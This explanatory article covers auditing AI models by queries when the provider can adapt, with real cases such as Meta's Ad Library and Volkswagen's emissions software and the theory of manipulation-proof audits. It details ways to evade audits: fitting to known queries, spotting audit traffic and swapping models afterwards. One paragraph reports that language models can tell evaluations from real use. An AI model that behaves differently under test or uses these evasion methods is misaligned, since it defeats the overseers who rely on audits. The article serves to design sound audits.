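# Auditing AI models when the provider can adapt to the audit

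## How an audit by queries works and when a provider can adapt to it

An audit of an AI model is an independent check of whether the model meets a stated standard, such as treating men and women alike. The auditor may be a regulator, a hired firm, a team of researchers or a group of users. The provider, which is the organisation that runs the model, usually keeps the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's outputs) private. Without access to these internals, the auditor can only send the model inputs and record its answers, which researchers call black-box auditing. Black-box auditing matters in law as well as in research. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) describes how online platforms meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act and Digital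 Services Act through interfaces that they build specially for auditors.

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications, and a regulator suspects that the model favours men. The regulator assembles 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, submits them to the model and records the decisions. These 400 applications are the audit set. The regulator uses them as evidence of how the lender will treat the many thousands of other people whose applications it will decide. A violation that shows up in the audit can count against the lender directly, but a clean result is harder to interpret because the regulator has to reason from the applications it sent to all those it did not send.

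### The demographic parity gap

Suppose the model approves 120 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women, so the approval rates are 0.60 and 0.45. The demographic parity gap is the rate of positive decisions in one group minus the rate in the other, which here is 0.15. It ranges from -1 to 1, and zero means equal rates. The auditor sets a threshold to decide whether the lender passes. If the regulator tolerates a gap of up to 0.10 in either direction, this lender fails.

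Some auditors use the ratio of the two rates instead. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender would fail that test too, since 0.45 is 75% of 0.60.

Most theoretical work on manipulated audits uses the demographic parity gap, partly because it needs no ground truth, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). Calculating it requires only the model's decisions and each applicant's group. Many other fairness measures compare the model's decisions with the correct ones, which are often unknowable for loans because an applicant whom the lender refuses never gets the chance to repay.

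The same simplicity makes the gap easy to fake, which is the other reason it suits this research. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) calls it the easiest fairness measure for a platform to manipulate, because it depends only on outcomes and ignores how well the model performs on each group. A lender can close the gap by approving a few more women, whether or not they are likely to repay.

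*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how many answers a provider must change to pass the audit. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by one divided by the size of that group. The provider must therefore change at least (gap − threshold) × (size of the smaller group) answers. Our lender's gap exceeds the threshold by 0.05 and each group has 200 people, so it must change ten of its 400 answers. If the audit set had 360 men and 40 women, with the same approval rates, two changes would be enough. Two changes would also hide an excess of 0.01 in a balanced set of 400.

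### What a random sample shows when the provider is honest

If nobody is cheating, the auditor can estimate the gap in approval rates between two groups by drawing n applicants at random from each, submitting their applications, and subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses this procedure as a baseline for more sophisticated ones. Estimating the true gap to within an error ε this way takes on the order of 1/ε² queries per group.

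The result follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Applied to the difference between the two approval rates, it puts the chance of an error of ε or more at no higher than 2·exp(-nε²). For 95% confidence, n has to be about 3.7/ε². An error of at most 0.05 then takes 1,476 applicants per group, and an error of at most 0.01 takes nearly 37,000. Halving the error quadruples the work. By the same formula, the regulator's 200 applicants per group pin the lender's gap down only to within about 0.14, so the measured 0.15 is weaker evidence than it looks. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and a calculation tailored to these approval rates would give a somewhat narrower range.)

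The formula doesn't include the number of people the lender serves or the complexity of its model, so auditing a neural network with billions of weights takes no more queries than auditing a one-line rule. An auditor can't expect to do much better in general. Yan and Zhang proved that, for sufficiently rich families of models, some cases require on the order of 1/ε² queries even if the auditor chooses each query based on the earlier answers.

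The size of the sample from each group does matter. If women made up a tenth of applicants and the regulator sampled without regard to sex, it would need nearly 15,000 applications to collect 1,476 from women. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore proposes the minimum number of samples from each group as the natural measure of how much work an audit requires. The method also extends to more than two groups. The auditor in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) estimates every group's rate, compares all the pairs and reports the largest difference. These calculations are simple, but *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) says that all but a few studies overlook the statistics of audits. It gives formulas for planning a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting unfairness.

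An audit by queries relies on three assumptions, and a provider with something to hide can violate any of them. The model must not depend on which applications the auditor drew. The auditor must receive the same answers that ordinary applicants would receive. The model that answered must keep making the decisions after the audit.

### Before, during and after the audit

A provider that knows some or all of the audit inputs can fit its model to them before the audit, so that the model behaves well on those inputs and differently elsewhere. This breaks the first assumption. Even if the applications were a random sample of the population, they are no longer random with respect to the model, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Making more queries from the same known list does not help.

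*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can certify a model as more than 99% accurate on the audit data when its accuracy on fresh data from the same distribution is below 30%. The provider can do this without giving any false answers, and can deploy exactly the model that the auditor tested. Providers often have the opportunity, because many audits use public datasets, and when one company audits another's model, it typically discloses the test data with nothing to ensure that the provider has finished the model first.

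During the audit, the provider can answer the auditor differently from its users. The lender works out which applications come from the regulator and changes ten of the answers, without changing its model. The audit assumes that the regulator sees the same answers as applicants, which is no longer true. Even a perfectly random sample then gives a precise estimate of how the lender answers the regulator, rather than how it answers applicants.

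To adapt to an audit, a provider has to recognise it, which is often easy. Current regulatory practice requires auditors to give platforms advance notice, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues in their 2025 paper, and a provider can identify any query that arrives through a special audit interface. The timing of the queries also matters. A provider that receives the whole audit set at once can work out the smallest set of changes before answering. If the auditor sends queries one at a time, the provider must commit to early answers without knowing the later queries, and the auditor can use those answers to choose the next query.

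An auditor who has only a provider's answers cannot tell whether they are deceptive, because a fair model could have given the same ones. For this reason, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) treat fairness and honesty as separate questions, with separate tests. A provider can be unfair and conceal it, or be fair and still misreport its answers. The researchers argue that discrimination and its concealment call for different legal responses.

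After the audit, the provider can replace the model. The auditor's estimate may have been correct at the time, but the third assumption then fails, because the estimate describes a model that is no longer in use. Yan and Zhang, who cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for gaming a test, suppose that a company might make such a change to raise its profits. Their one restriction is that the new model must give the same answers as the old one on the audit set, since otherwise the auditor could expose the change by sending the same queries again.

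Under that restriction, the company can still change the gap considerably. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) gives an example with twelve people, six in each group. At the time of the audit, the model gives a positive decision to four people in the first group and two in the second, a gap of 1/3. The company then switches to a model that gives a positive decision to five people in the first group and one in the second. The gap is now 2/3, yet every answer the auditor recorded is still correct. In an example from Yan and Zhang, the auditor queries a random half of one group, which is enough for an accurate estimate. If the model can take any pattern of decisions on the other half, the company can still shift the gap by as much as 1/2.

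Researchers tend to study one of these moments at a time, and their guarantees hold only for the behaviour they assumed. The 2024 paper by Godinot and colleagues assumes the answers during the audit are genuine and lets the provider change the model later. The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues assumes the provider leaves the model alone but falsifies the answers. Luck and colleagues assume that cryptography holds the provider to a single model, and examine what the provider did before the cryptography began. A method that is sound under one set of assumptions can be useless under another, so it is worth checking which moment any claim of a robust audit covers.

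In every case the party that adapts is the provider, an organisation with an interest in the result. This differs from a model recognising by itself that it is being tested, which large language models can do to some extent. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve of these models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The lender's audit could go wrong even if its model were a simple scoring formula, because the company's staff could recognise the audit themselves. The two problems also need different remedies. Holding a provider to one set of weights stops it from swapping models, but does not help if those weights already produce one behaviour under test and another in use.

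### Hypothesis classes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Proposals for dealing with an adapting provider draw on one idea from learning theory and two from cryptography.

A hypothesis class is the set of all models that the provider might be using. It might contain all linear classifiers, which approve an applicant if a fixed weighted sum of their characteristics passes a cut-off, or all decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. In the 2024 framework of Godinot and colleagues, the provider declares its class before the audit begins, which lets the auditor infer some answers from others. For example, if a linear classifier approves two applicants, it must also approve anyone whose figures lie on the line between theirs. The version space is the set of models in the class that agree with every recorded answer. Its diameter is the largest difference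 between the gaps of any two of these models, and it measures how far a later change of model could move the result. The auditor can infer nothing about one applicant from an answer about another if the class is flexible enough to contain every possible pattern of decisions, or if the auditor has no useful information about the class.

A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data. The lender computes a string from its model's weights and a random number, then gives the string to the regulator. In a sound scheme, the string is hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that the lender cannot feasibly produce a different model later and pass it off as the committed one. Binding is meant to prevent a change of model after the audit. It does not ensure that the model is good, and a lender that has already seen the audit set can commit to a model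 fitted to that set. The string also does not show which model is answering a given customer, so the lender has to prove for each decision that the answer came from the committed model.

Such proofs must not expose the model, so the lender can use a zero-knowledge proof. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a way to prove that a mathematical statement is true without revealing information that may have been useful in finding that out. Here the lender is the prover and the regulator is the verifier, and the statement might be that the committed model has a gap of at most 0.10 on these 400 applications. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the regulator accepts. Soundness means that a lender whose model fails the test cannot convince the regulator, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the regulator learns nothing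 about the model beyond the truth of the statement. Because the statement covers only these 400 applications, a lender that built its model around them could prove it without lying.

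## Documented cases of different behaviour under inspection

The lender in the examples so far is invented, but real companies have also behaved differently under inspection. The evidence against them varies in strength, from a guilty plea to an unexplained discrepancy. Two of the most instructive cases involve an advertising database and a car engine rather than an audited AI model.

### Meta's Ad Library

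In 2024 Japanese regulators were complaining about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including fraudulent investment schemes and celebrity endorsements faked with AI. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. These details come from internal documents reviewed by Reuters for an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, reprinted in the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2025).

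The regulators were checking on Meta through its Ad Library, a public database of ads searchable by keyword. Meta's staff knew this and, according to the documents, worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads there. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and then none for four days running. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

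Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries to imitate what regulators there might search for. It also changed the ad library so that each new search triggered a fresh check of the ads it returned, giving any ad an inspector looked up a second screening.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because Meta also removes them from its platforms. He said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

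Stone is right that the deletions were real, and Reuters describes them the same way. But real deletions can still make the search results a worse guide to the platform. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the total by 5%, while the number regulators see falls to zero. The fall in user reports is better evidence, since those reports aren't limited to a list of keywords, but it reflects all of Meta's anti-scam work and can't show how much the keyword searches contributed.

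Meta adapted mainly before the audit, by learning the likely queries and adjusting the platform to them. Godinot and colleagues use the case to motivate their 2026 paper, although the provider in their model falsifies its answers, whereas Meta gave regulators accurate results from a database it had selectively cleaned.

Meta's handling of scam ads has since led to lawsuits. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. It alleges that Meta knowingly profited from fraud while telling the public that it was preventing it (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta calls the suit "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The allegation is broader than how Meta prepared for regulators' searches, and a court could rule on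 it without settling whether the searches misled anyone.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

There is no doubt that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests deliberately, because the company pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US market in 2006 and concluded that they could not both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat the test. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory while the car followed a published standard driving pattern. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and kept the car within the limit during the test, then cut back the emission controls on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars were affected and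 that their emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard.

In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University presented the first public evidence that some Volkswagen cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. They had measured emissions on the road, and regulators could not have found the difference by repeating the official laboratory test.

The discrepancy alone did not prove cheating, and for more than 18 months Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations attributing it to innocent technical faults. California's air regulator, working with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and tested cars itself. Meanwhile Volkswagen installed an update that made the software in cars already on the road better at recognising a test, but presented it as a fix for durability and emissions problems. The EPA formally accused the company in September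 2015, and in January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

Volkswagen adapted during the audit by making its cars behave differently for the inspector than for customers. The same software ran in both cases, so an inspector who checked that the cars on sale were identical to the car in the laboratory would have found nothing wrong.

The EPA responded by making its tests less predictable. A week after its accusation, it told all manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), that it might now test any vehicle under whatever conditions could reasonably occur in normal driving. Asked for details, the official in charge, Chris Grundler, told reporters, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are." Cook (2015), in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*, quotes him adding that the companies didn't need to know. Manufacturers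 still knew the emissions limit they had to meet, and the agency withheld only how it would check. It warned in the letter that the extra tests could delay certification and add mileage to the test cars.

### Facebook's data for researchers

Other cases are harder to interpret. Social Science One, a partnership between Facebook and a group of academics, gave researchers data on how people viewed, clicked and shared links, to help them study the spread of false information. In September 2021 it emerged that the US data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, because Facebook had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect.

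Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published, as Feinberg reported in the *Independent*. Gary King, a co-chair of Social Science One, said that by then at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and dozens of papers had relied on it, according to press coverage reposted on Slashdot as *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. King expected some of the errors to matter little and others to be serious. His former co-chair, Nathaniel Persily, called the episode a fundamental breach of Facebook's promises and an argument for government regulation. Facebook told Business Insider that a technical issue had caused the error, that it had informed the affected partners itself, and that it was working on a correction.

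Nobody has produced evidence that Facebook deliberately left users without clear political leanings out of the data. The omission may have made political misinformation on the platform look worse than it was, because people with clear leanings probably see more of it than other users do. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the episode in their 2025 paper as an observed discrepancy between how a platform behaves in audits and how it really operates. The discrepancy was real, but it is weak support for the claim that platforms manipulate audits. The case does show that researchers can work for more than a year with data that misrepresent a platform, and that it took a second source to reveal the problem.

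### The 2020 election study

The second dispute about Facebook concerns an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of users a news feed in reverse chronological order and compared it with Facebook's usual algorithmically ranked feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. One could easily conclude from this that the algorithm protects people from misinformation.

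The academics had negotiated strong protections, but the terms did not require Meta to keep its algorithm unchanged. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, it could not censor the findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

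Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment. Meta intended these temporary changes to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data on how often users viewed news from more than a thousand outlets. From election day, 3 November 2020, until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the published result.

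A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. The share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed was 59.1% of the share in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unaffected, the figure without them would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78%. The normal algorithm would then have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22%, roughly half the published effect. The correction is smaller than this because the period of lower exposure overlapped with only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Its size is also uncertain because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of misinformation after the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect. It is still fairly clear that the correction would reduce the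 published effect.

Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The press had also reported some of the changes, and a committee of the US House of Representatives later described them. The exact timing and effect of most of the changes remain unknown outside Meta. Manoel Ribeiro also criticised the study in 2024, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite him when they say that the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study.

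This case is quite unlike Volkswagen's because Meta had an obvious reason for the changes that had nothing to do with the researchers, and the changes affected ordinary users. It fits best with the problem of a model that changes after an audit, because the experiment's results applied to a feed that no longer existed once Meta withdrew the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues say that companies could conceivably alter their algorithms to look better when they know they are being studied, but they do not accuse Meta of having done so. They complain that platforms keep no public register of significant changes to their algorithms, while academics register their experiments in advance.

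### Language models in public rankings

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and advertised a high score on LMArena. LMArena is a public ranking in which people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from a different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release.

Meta's announcement disclosed that the model's LMArena score came from an "experimental chat version". LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The released version placed far lower when it entered the ranking.

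The voters had therefore judged answers that ordinary users of the released model would not get, which breaks the same assumption that Volkswagen's software broke. Meta was more open than Volkswagen, because it labelled the version, however briefly, and outsiders could download the released weights and compare. If only the provider could run the model, outsiders would have needed statistical tests to tell which model was answering.

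### Why providers usually know about an audit

In both the Ad Library and the Volkswagen case, the company knew how the inspectors would check. Audits are easy to recognise partly because they need to be fair to the companies. A test that can lead to a fine should treat competitors alike and give results that a court can check, and a published procedure is the simplest way to achieve both. An auditor who needs a company's data or a special interface also has to ask for it, which alerts the company.

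The law mostly relies on the company's cooperation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The Act bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. These rules address auditors' reasons to be lenient, but they do little about a platform that prepares for an audit it has commissioned itself.

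The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets most providers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit assess their own compliance. Authorities can demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models, through an interface or by other technical means. It must state its purpose and set a deadline when it requests access, so the provider learns of the evaluation before it begins.

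The Act allows national market surveillance authorities to remotely use powers they already have over other products, including inspecting without notice and obtaining samples under a cover identity. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' statement that regulators must notify platforms in advance therefore does not hold for all of EU law, though it may describe the usual practice.

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. However, the audit generally compares selection rates in historical data, and an auditor who works from a company's records without querying the tool depends on the company for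 evidence as well as access.

### How common is evasion?

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often companies evade inspection. Each case came to light through evidence from outside the inspection, such as leaked documents, measurements on the road or a second set of data. A provider that evades an audit and leaves no such evidence is recorded as having passed, and nobody has counted the audits in which a provider could have cheated but did not. The cases do establish that companies can evade inspection and sometimes have strong financial reasons to, which is enough to justify designing audits with evasion in mind.

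A faulty data export or an emergency product change can produce the same discrepancy as deliberate deception, and Volkswagen exploited this ambiguity when it blamed technical faults. The auditor's estimate is wrong whatever the cause, but investigators must establish intent to decide on a penalty. That requires evidence from inside the company, which queries cannot supply.

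## Choosing queries that leave no room for a later change of model

The auditor's choice of queries determines how far the recorded answers restrain a provider that later changes its model. Answers to well-chosen queries can settle so many other decisions by implication that no permitted change moves the result far. At ICML 2022, Yan and Zhang developed this idea into a theory of manipulation-proof auditing, in which the estimate must stay accurate whichever permitted model the provider adopts afterwards.

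### The rules of the game

The auditor knows the provider's hypothesis class H but not which model h* in the class the provider is running. The auditor also knows how applicants' characteristics are distributed within each group, so it can calculate the demographic parity gap μ(h) of any candidate model h without asking the provider. In practice, this requires a large pool of realistic applications, but not the decisions on them. The auditor sends inputs one at a time, sees the model's true answers and then announces an estimate of μ(h*).

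The provider may then switch to any model in the version space, which for an audit set S is:

V = {h in H : h(x) = h*(x) for every x in S}

The diameter of V is the spread of these models' gaps:

diam(V) = max μ(h) − min μ(h), taken over all h in V

For a tolerated error ε, the audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate lies within ε of μ(h) for every h in V. The auditor can achieve this exactly when the diameter is at most 2ε, because the midpoint between the smallest and largest gaps is then within ε of every gap in between. If the diameter is more than 2ε, then for any estimate, the provider could switch to a permitted model that makes it wrong by more than ε. An auditor who wants to estimate the gap to within 0.05 must keep querying until the gaps of the remaining models span no more than 0.10. The estimate is then accurate for the present model too, since the model that answered the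 queries is in V.

### A lender with a single cut-off

Suppose a lender ranks 1,000 applicants by a score, from position 1 (the worst) to position 1,000 (the best), and approves everyone above some cut-off. There are 1,001 possible models, from the one that approves everybody to the one that approves nobody.

The auditor first submits the applicant in position 500. If the lender approves this applicant, it must also approve everyone higher up, and 500 possible cut-offs remain. If it refuses, it must also refuse everyone lower down, and 501 remain. The auditor then keeps submitting the applicant in the middle of the remaining range. Each query halves the number of possible cut-offs, and because 2^10 is 1,024, ten queries always leave just one. The version space then contains a single model and has a diameter of zero. Unless the lender leaves the class, it can't change its model without contradicting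 an earlier answer.

Often the auditor can stop sooner. Suppose men hold the top 500 positions and women the bottom 500. Moving the cut-off by one position changes the decision for one person, which changes the gap by 1/500, or 0.002. Five queries leave at most 32 possible cut-offs, whose gaps differ by at most 0.062. An auditor who tolerates an error of 0.05 can accept a range of 0.10, so five queries are enough. If men and women alternate in the ranking instead, the gap is at most 0.002 wherever the cut-off lies, so the same auditor can estimate it closely enough without querying the model or learning anything about it.

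Random queries also narrow down a cut-off, but less efficiently. After 200 of them, the highest refused applicant and the lowest approved one are about ten positions apart on average. With models this simple, even an unplanned audit leaves the lender little room to change the cut-off later.

### Where a random sample fails

A random sample gives much weaker protection when a model's answer about one applicant implies nothing about its answers about others. This is the case in Yan and Zhang's example, where the auditor queries a random half of one group. That group has 2n people, where n is 1/ε². Every model in the class refuses everyone in the other group, so the gap is the first group's approval rate.

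For an error of 0.05, n is 400, so the first group might consist of 800 women. The auditor draws 400 of them at random and finds that the lender refuses them all. The estimate of zero is correct, because the lender does refuse all 800. After the audit, the lender approves the 400 women the auditor did not query. This contradicts none of its earlier answers, but the gap is now 1/2.

The diameter in this example is 1/2 whatever the lender answers, because the lender can still decide the other 400 cases either way. If the lender had approved half of the sample, the estimate would have been 0.50, and the lender could have moved the true figure anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The auditor can shrink the diameter here only by querying more women, not by choosing a different 400.

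### The Cost function

Yan and Zhang use a game between the auditor and an imaginary adversary to work out how many queries an auditor needs in general. In each round the auditor names an input and the adversary chooses any answer that leaves at least one model in the class consistent with all the answers so far. The game ends when the diameter of the version space is at most 2ε. The auditor tries to finish in as few rounds as possible while the adversary tries to prolong the game. The adversary represents the fact that the auditor doesn't know which model the provider has, so a plan that works against the adversary works against every model in the class.

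The state of the game is the version space V, and Cost(V) is the number of further queries needed when both sides play perfectly:

Cost(V) = 0, if diam(V) ≤ 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to input x), otherwise

For each possible input x, the auditor assumes the model will give whichever of the two possible answers leaves more work. The best input is the one that leaves the least work in this worse case. The remaining work is defined recursively, so the auditor calculates it backwards, starting from version spaces that are already small enough.

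The first cut-off example, with men at the top of the ranking, has a Cost of exactly five when ε is 0.05. The binary search shows that five queries are enough. Four are too few because four yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 16 ways, each of which leaves an unbroken run of possible cut-offs. A run with a diameter of at most 0.10 contains at most 51 cut-offs, or 101 if it includes the point where the gap is largest. Sixteen such runs can therefore cover at most 15 × 51 + 101 = 866 of the 1,001 cut-offs.

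In the optimal auditing algorithm, the auditor starts with the whole class H and always submits an input that minimises the largest Cost any answer could leave. After each answer, the auditor discards the models it rules out, stopping when the diameter of the remaining set is small enough. Each query lowers the remaining Cost by at least one, so the audit takes at most Cost(H) queries.

No deterministic auditor, meaning one whose next query depends only on the answers so far, can guarantee success with fewer than Cost(H) queries. For any query, the adversary has an answer that lowers the Cost by at most one. After Cost(H) − 1 queries, the Cost is still at least one, so the version space contains two models whose gaps differ by more than 2ε. Both models would have given the same answers, so the auditor would have sent them the same queries and announced the same estimate. That estimate must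 be wrong by more than ε for at least one of them.

### Comparison with sampling and with learning the model

Yan and Zhang compare their optimum with two simpler strategies. They first show that Cost(H) is at most of order ln|H|/ε², where |H| is the number of models in the class. This bound is ln|H| times the 1/ε² of ordinary random sampling.

The logarithm comes from guarding against a switch of model. An ordinary sample has to be representative only for the model that the provider is running, but here the measured gap must be within ε of the true gap for every model in the class at once. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a random sample gives an error of more than ε for any given model. Adding these chances over all the models shows that a random sample of order ln|H|/ε² has a positive chance of being accurate for every model. Such a sample must therefore exist, and the auditor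 can search for one before contacting the provider. If the provider later switches to a model that gives the same answers to the sampled queries, the measured gap stays the same and is still within ε of the true gap.

The logarithm grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand models to about 14 for a million. But a class that contains every pattern of decisions on N applicants has 2^N models. The logarithm of that number is about 0.7N, and the bound then exceeds the number of applicants.

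The other strategy is active learning, in which the auditor reconstructs the model. The auditor queries only inputs on which the models consistent with the answers so far disagree, since the answer to any other query is already known. If the reconstructed model differs from the real one on at most a share α of applicants, its gap is wrong by at most α/p, where p is the smaller group's share of applicants. For example, if women are a fifth of applicants, a reconstructed model that is wrong about 1% of applicants gives the gap to within 0.05.

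Yan and Zhang show that for CAL, a standard active-learning method, Cost(H) is at most of order θ·ln|H|·ln(1/ε). The disagreement coefficient θ measures how large a region of inputs the remaining models still disagree on as they become more alike. For the cut-off lender, θ is at most 2. Models that differ from the true one on at most 1% of applicants have cut-offs within ten positions of the true cut-off on either side, so they disagree with the true model only within a stretch covering 2% of applicants.

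Ignoring constant factors, the sampling bound for the cut-off lender at an error of 0.05 is about 2,800 queries and the active-learning bound is about 40, while the true Cost is five. These are upper bounds and can be far too high. How they grow as ε shrinks is more informative. Halving ε quadruples the sampling bound but adds only a little to the active-learning bound if θ stays small. For rich classes, θ can be very large, and learning the model then saves no queries compared with sampling.

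### Why the best plan is hard to find

A complete plan is a decision tree, with an input at each branching point and one branch for each answer. Cost(H), the number of queries the best plan takes, is the depth of the shallowest tree that always ends with a small enough diameter. Calculating it is usually infeasible because the number of possible trees is enormous.

Yan and Zhang show that even approximating the Cost is hard, by relating it to the set cover problem. That problem is to pick as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they include every element. Suppose one model in the class refuses everybody, and every other model approves some applicants and has a clearly different gap. If the provider is running the model that refuses everybody, the auditor has to rule out all the others, and can rule out a model only by querying somebody it would approve. The auditor therefore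 needs the smallest group of applicants in which each of the other models would approve at least one person, which is a set cover problem.

Set cover is known to be hard to solve even approximately. Yan and Zhang use this result to show that no efficient algorithm can calculate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H|, unless every problem in the class NP has an algorithm much faster than experts believe possible. They count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of models. This is a generous standard, because a realistic class has far too many models to list.

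### A practical randomised algorithm

Yan and Zhang therefore offer a second algorithm that avoids calculating the Cost. It uses an online learner and an optimiser. The online learner guesses a model, corrects the guess when an answer contradicts it, and makes at most M mistakes in total. A simple example predicts each answer by majority vote among the models consistent with the answers so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of these models, so M is at most log₂|H|. The optimiser takes the models in the class that make no errors on one set of examples and searches for the one with the fewest errors on another set.

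The auditor starts from the learner's current guess and, without yet contacting the provider, looks for a small set of inputs T that would be enough to estimate the gap if the guess were right. Among all the models that agree with the guess on T, the auditor uses the optimiser to find the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest. If the two gaps differ by more than 2ε, T is too small, so the auditor raises the weight of every input on which either model disagrees with the guess, and adds an input to T once its weight passes a threshold drawn at random beforehand. The auditor repeats this until the two gaps are within 2ε of each other.

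The auditor sends T to the provider only at this point. If the answers match the guess, the audit ends, and the estimate is the midpoint of the two extreme gaps. If an answer differs, the learner produces a new guess, which can happen at most M times.

With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability that the auditor chooses, the number of queries is at most of order

Cost(H) · M · log(|H|M/δ) · log|X|

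where |X| is the number of possible inputs. The randomness affects only the length of the audit. Whenever the procedure stops, the diameter is at most 2ε, so the estimate is within ε for certain.

The guarantee is weak for small problems. For the cut-off lender, with δ at 0.05, the three extra factors multiply to more than 800 before any constants. With a Cost of five, the bound is therefore over 4,000 queries for a population of only 1,000. The bound is useful mainly for very large classes, where the logarithms are small compared with the number of models. Yan and Zhang note that their method of choosing T cannot do much better than the factor of log|H| · log|X|.

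### Experiments on small datasets

Yan and Zhang tested their algorithm on two datasets common in fairness research. COMPAS contains records of US defendants whom courts had scored for their risk of reoffending, divided into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. Student Performance contains school students' results, divided by sex. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and audited it with 20, 50, 80, 100 or 120 queries. They compared their algorithm with random sampling and with CAL, repeating each audit 50 times.

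Their algorithm left the smallest diameter on both datasets at every budget, and CAL generally did at least as well as random sampling. The ranking was less clear for the accuracy of the estimate, which they measured as the average error of 500 models drawn from the version space. One of the two adaptive methods usually beat random sampling, but which one depended on the budget. This fits the theory, since the algorithm chooses queries to bring the extreme gaps together, not to reduce the average error.

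The measured diameters may be somewhat too small because Yan and Zhang used an approximate search to find the most extreme models that fit the recorded answers. The search penalises disagreement with those answers. If it misses an extreme model, a provider with more computing power might find it.

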